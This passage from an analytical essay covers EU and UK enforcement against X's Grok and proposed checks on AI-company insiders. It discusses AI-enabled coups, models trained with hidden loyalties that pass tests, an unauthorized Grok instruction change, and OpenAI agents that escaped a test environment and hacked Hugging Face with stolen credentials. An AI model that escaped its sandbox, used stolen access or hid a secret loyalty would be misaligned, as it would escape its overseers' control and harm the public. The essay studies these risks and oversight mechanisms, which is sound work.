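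The section on elections has a similar gap. X listed false information, voter intimidation, foreign interference and fake accounts among the threats to elections, but not its owner or its chatbot, although the reporting period included the German election in which Musk backed the AfD. Some passages and most of the numbers are redacted in the published report, so the full version could contain more.

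X could leave Grok out of its assessment because the company decides what the assessment covers. It described the scope as its "designated service", the social network that the Commission named in 2023. If Grok is a separate product, X had no duty to assess it. But Article 34 also covers the service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", a phrase X repeated in its report without applying it to Grok.

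The act does not define "related system." Yaşar argues that Grok probably is one, because people can use it without leaving X and post its output directly, and because Musk announced that xAI and X would combine their data, models and staff. She also sees real uncertainty, because legislators wrote these rules for content made by others, and images that a platform generates itself fit them awkwardly. Vergnolle goes further, concluding from the three forms in which the group offers Grok that it is either part of X or a related system.

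Their reading is better. Otherwise an owner with several companies could easily exclude any feature from a platform's assessment by having a sister company supply it. Leaving Grok out also weakens later checks, because an auditor who accepts the company's scope will not ask about Grok either.

The Commission could avoid part of the argument by regulating Grok as a service in its own right. In late August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list of services that face the DSA's strictest rules, Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reported. It could do the same for Grok if enough people in the EU use it, and X could then no longer treat the chatbot as another company's product.

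### The investigations

The Commission opened its case on Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special report before doing so. The case concerns Articles 34, 35 and 42, the last of which covers reporting. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains that a platform must produce such a report when a new function significantly changes its risks.

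This should be an easier case than the one on X's recommender. Nobody disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal, and the Commission can use X's own reports to show that X failed to assess Grok. But more than ten months later it does not appear to have issued preliminary findings, and Vergnolle was still treating the case as open on 3 December. She argues that if the Commission cannot secure real consequences here, it is unlikely to do so for disinformation, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

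Regulators elsewhere have used other laws:

| Authority | What it is examining | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | X's duties to protect users from illegal content | Opened an investigation in January 2026 and was still publishing updates in October |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Whether X processed Europeans' personal data lawfully, and assessed the risks first | Opened an inquiry in February 2026 |
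| The UK's Information Commissioner | Whether Grok's use of personal data was lawful, fair and transparent | Opened an investigation in February 2026 |
| Italy's data protection authority | Deepfakes of real people, made without a legal basis | Issued a warning in January 2026 |

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the data protection cases, which do not depend on whether Grok is part of X. Regulators treat an edited photograph as a use of the victim's personal data, so they ask whether the company had a lawful reason to process that data and had built in protections. The same reasoning might one day help a politician whose face or voice Grok has copied, although laws on free expression would give a political parody much more protection.

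Several governments, including those of India, Japan, Indonesia and Malaysia, opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. A block takes effect faster than a fine, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for ordinary purposes.

Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. If the fine were based on the $3.2 billion that SpaceX's AI unit earned in 2025, the maximum would be $320 million. Ofcom has much less power to act quickly. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service only while the breach continues. Even a temporary order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim measures itself, with safeguards. The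 letter is not about Grok, but these limits matter for any operator who can withdraw a feature when regulators object and restore it later.

An EU ban on AI tools that make such images also took effect at the beginning of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that more legislation is the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce existing rules. But a clear ban has one advantage over a duty to assess risk, because the company cannot decide that the ban doesn't apply to its chatbot.

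Officials have done much less about Grok's political answers. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, and a Polish minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission after it insulted Polish politicians. Both responses concerned insults to politicians, so they are a poor model for protecting voters from a hidden slant. When the Commission described its Grok investigation, it named illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, but not elections. Its separate investigation of X's recommender system covers electoral risks. An instruction that slanted Grok's answers about a candidate could therefore fall outside both investigations unless the Commission widened one of them.

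## Checks on AI developers who could misuse their own systems

In May 2025, someone at xAI made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions that caused it to raise South African politics in unrelated conversations. Every company that builds AI models has people who could do the same. Most staff would never try, but insiders can do things with a model that its customers cannot, and this could make a few of them its most dangerous users.

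Insiders get the strongest models first. On 15 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model that only its staff could use. This model, called Model 2 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Insiders may also work with fewer safeguards. The company trains the model it gives customers to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters. Developers usually also keep versions without the refusal training, because staff need to know what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A small number of insiders can also change the model that everyone else uses.

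A customer who wants help with a crime has to trick the model or its filters, while a senior executive may only have to ask a colleague for access. Customers probably do more harm in total at present, because executives are few and have a lot to lose. But a single executive could do far more damage than a single customer, and the employees responsible for stopping him may report to him.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

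The best-known account of where this could lead is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research group Forethought. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Forethought's newsletter summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and adds that even established democracies could be at risk. The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

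A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to seize or hold power, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only one person, that person would need very few people to cooperate.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while covertly serving one person. An insider would have to train this loyalty into the model, which would then have to behave normally in tests. The company might sell the model to ministries and armed forces, none of which would know whom it served. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a disloyal model could pass the loyalty on to later ones.

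An AI company's leaders could misuse exclusive access to a model without tampering with it. If AI speeds up AI research, one company could pull far ahead of the others, and a few of its leaders would decide who could use its best model and how many copies to run. They could set thousands of copies to work on planning or hacking while everyone else had older models.

### How likely this is

A coup of this kind needs abilities that AI does not clearly have yet. Hacking is probably the closest, and it is a serious ability, but it is far from commanding an army. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

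Competition is another obstacle, because several companies have models of similar strength and a plotter would face rivals and governments with tools nearly as good as his. Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap could widen once AI does most of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found some support for this at Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

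The state would also still have soldiers, and it could cut the power to a data center. The argument probably depends mainly on whether the state keeps that kind of control. If governments keep people in charge of weapons and essential services, a disloyal model can do a lot of damage but cannot easily rule. If they hand those jobs to AI before anyone can check it for hidden loyalties, the argument becomes much stronger.

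A plotter would also take a risk, because an AI system able to seize a country for him might keep control itself or serve someone who had tampered with it earlier. That risk would deter a careful plotter, but not everyone who attempts a coup is careful.

Nobody has tried to stage a coup with AI, so any estimate of the risk rests on reasoning about future systems. A full coup looks unlikely in the next year or two. But an AI company's leader would need far less capability to slant a chatbot's answers before an election, or to have an unreleased model search for weaknesses in a critic's accounts, and would have more everyday reasons to do so. The checks against these abuses are largely the same as those against a coup.

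Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several outside parties. They ask governments to oversee the leading projects more closely, set principles for government use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Using more than one supplier is the only proposal that works even if a developer is entirely dishonest, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model would not be in another's.

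### Joint approval of changes

The simplest safeguard is to record every change to a model's instructions and require at least two people to approve each one. Software companies already do this for important code. Whoever wrote the May 2025 change to Grok got around a review process, so the approval step also has to be hard to bypass.

One weakness is that a boss can choose whom to ask. Suppose 20 engineers have the authority to approve a change, and each would refuse an improper one nine times out of ten. If an executive asks them one after another, the chance that all 20 refuse is

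0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Suppose a company's owner needs one other person to approve a request, and each person he asks has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing. If he can ask up to 20 people, he would get approval about 88 percent of the time. If a single named reviewer had to agree, he would get it 10 percent of the time. The example exaggerates his chances, since each person who refuses becomes another witness, but it shows why the requester should not choose the second approver and preferably should not be able to fire them.

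A company can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of the instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders could not work out the text from the code, but if the company later had to hand over the text, they could use the code to check that nobody had edited it.

An owner can get around these measures by ordering engineers to run a different file or by ending the practice. The measures also do little about training, where an insider would have to plant a secret loyalty. Finding one there takes much deeper access. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its training data or internal workings, failed. The hidden objective was a harmless quirk, and a determined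 insider would probably hide a loyalty better.

### Rules that a model should apply to its own maker

Another approach is to train the model to refuse to help with such misuse. Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train Claude. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. One of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

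OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is less explicit about OpenAI itself. It ranks OpenAI's basic rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the company's models, then users' requests. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI ruled out using its models to erode participation in civic life and wrote that they should not act to benefit OpenAI unless explicitly told to. That exception shows the document's limits. It mainly protects the public from OpenAI's customers and leaves OpenAI to restrain itself.

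Neither company's rules can stop an insider who uses a version of the model without the refusal training, or who retrains it. Anthropic's January text also covers only its mainline models for general release, so it need not apply to a model that only staff can use.

The problem of retraining is hard to solve. If a model resisted its maker's attempts to change it, nobody could correct its mistakes, and a model with bad values would resist as much as one with good values. Anthropic's answer is that Claude may decline to take part in something wrong but should not use deception or sabotage to resist being corrected or shut down. This seems the right choice while nobody can verify a model's values. It means that a published rule can stop an executive who only types a request, but not one who controls the training.

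Publishing the rules still helps. Staff can point to the text when they object to an order, and outsiders can notice when a company weakens it, as they could with X's synthetic media rule in 2025. Anthropic has already loosened one set of promises. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. He also objected that a newer compliance framework had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable defense in a fast-moving field, but an insider would do the harm through internal use.

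### Trusts and safety committees

A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees do not depend on Amodei for their positions, and a board they chose could dismiss him. But the trustees do not see what staff do with models from day to day. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public, which will bring in shareholders with no particular attachment to the trust.

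In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the formal power it needed, but it lost because the staff and investors backed Altman.

In May 2024, weeks after dismantling a team that worked on AI safety, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). That September it became an independent committee of the board with authority to delay the release of models (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's powers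 one of the conditions for letting OpenAI restructure. This makes it harder for the company to abolish the committee, because it would have to answer to two elected officials.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee uses its power. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI when the committee had learned of the summer's breaches by AI agents, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's advice. A power to delay releases also would not stop insiders from using a model they never release.

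These arrangements work less well where one person controls the votes. Musk can choose SpaceX's directors, and Mark Zuckerberg can choose Meta's, so a committee of either board would have to discipline someone who can remove its members.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An employee who sees misuse can tell someone outside the company. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details, which is roughly what one would expect if the agreements were keeping them quiet.

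California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate it. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law would not protect an engineer who reported that a founder had slanted a chatbot before an election, although other laws might if the founder had committed a crime. It also does not protect staff who report to outside evaluators such as METR.

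That gap became important in the autumn. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact and that Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

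Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not finished removing it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and said they feared the company might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors can see.

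OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations of its rules on handling information. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not published the specifics.

OpenAI could be right. An AI company has secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and it cannot let each employee decide what to send to an outside organization. The dismissals did not suppress METR's report, which was already out, and the reason OpenAI gave Wang had nothing to do with METR. But outsiders can't tell which account is right, and even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three decisions, the next employee who deals with an auditor now has a reason to say less.

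A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what staff may share, and by letting someone other than management decide whether an employee broke that agreement. OpenAI's board committee could make that decision, though a state official would be a better choice. Congress could also weaken the existing protection. According to Calvin, a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

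### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has publicly examined Anthropic more than any other outside group has, and has been willing to criticize the company. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Three later assessments, of a model and of two parts of the August risk report, came with very different access:

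| Assessment | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part. It redacted nothing |
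| AI's effect on research, November | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was the bluntest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

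Anthropic could have vetoed all of this and did not. It deserves credit for that, as does METR for publishing the terms. Anthropic used its power more in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the redactions as protecting information that could help other developers catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions existed. Such limits are probably normal when evaluators get deeper access, because more of what they see is confidential.

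The reviews barely cover insiders. In the August report, Anthropic comes closest to addressing secret loyalties when it argues that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", but that argument takes up less than a page in a section of more than 60 pages. A short argument can be good, and the company might rely on access controls it prefers not to describe. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz drew attention to an instance, reported by the company, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. If nobody was watching the agents, it would have been hard to know later what an employee had asked them to do.

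Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The complaint about authority is the stronger one. METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It did the September assessment under an unpaid agreement and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The October review was harsh despite METR's ties to the company. But Anthropic decides who gets access. Ticong (2026), citing a Financial Times story, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security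 Institute, a government body, test Mythos 5.1 before release. METR did test that model.

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, including to how the company trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. That access would be the most useful step yet against secret loyalties, which an evaluator is much more likely to find in training data than in a finished model's answers. But unlike METR, bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

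### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, and on 3 December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

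This would be a real change for SpaceX, which owns xAI, since Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. It is also the first time the leading American developers have all promised the government an outside auditor.

The promise has most of the weaknesses of a check that a platform owner sets up for himself. Each company hires its own auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets a platform choose its auditor, but it sets a yearly deadline and rules on fees. The accord's published milestones include neither.

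The accord's scope may be a bigger problem. The White House described the controls as a way to make sure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents did something nobody at OpenAI had asked for. An executive who orders a model to do something improper is a different case, because the model would be doing what he expected. An auditor could follow the accord fully without ever asking who used the strongest model or for what purpose.

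The government is not a neutral supervisor either. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the accord, and Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. Trump can fire both men, and Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the people who might misuse AI. A president could use the task force to protect the public from a company's founder, but he could also use it to learn which companies would remove their safeguards for him.

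### Where AI companies differ from platforms

Musk's fake Harris video was public, so reporters could check it against X's rule without his permission. If he instead asked an unreleased model to write thousands of messages tailored to undecided voters, outsiders might see some of the messages but would have no way to know which model wrote them or who gave the order. The difficulty on a platform is getting someone to act on a visible violation, whereas misuse inside an AI company may be unknown to anyone outside it.

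Employees and internal records matter much more as checks on AI developers than on platform owners. A platform owner can post a deepfake from his phone, but an executive who wanted to make an AI model secretly loyal today would probably need help from several engineers, any of whom could refuse or report him. That protection is shrinking as AI takes over more of the work. Calvin, in a list of complaints, cited the figure that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If a model can do most of the training work itself, an executive needs fewer people, and the model's own willingness to refuse matters more.

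AI companies are easier to check than platforms in some ways. A late ruling on a false post is almost useless, but a secret loyalty trained into a model might go unused for years, so an annual audit could find it before it does harm. Large customers also have more power over an AI developer than users have over a platform. A defense ministry can insist on inspecting how a company trained a model before buying it, or run a rival's model alongside it. And free speech law, which protects most of what a platform owner posts, would not protect an executive who used a model to break into someone's email.

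The most useful record would be a log of who used the strongest internal models, which safeguards were off at the time, and how much computing power they used, with a copy held by someone the company cannot overrule. Researchers would dislike having outsiders read their work, and the copy would be a target for spies. The log could leave out the text of most requests, and investigators could ask for that text only if they stated a reason. A determined founder could still use a machine that the log did not cover, but would then need someone's help to hide it. The milestones that the six companies accepted in December do not include such a log.
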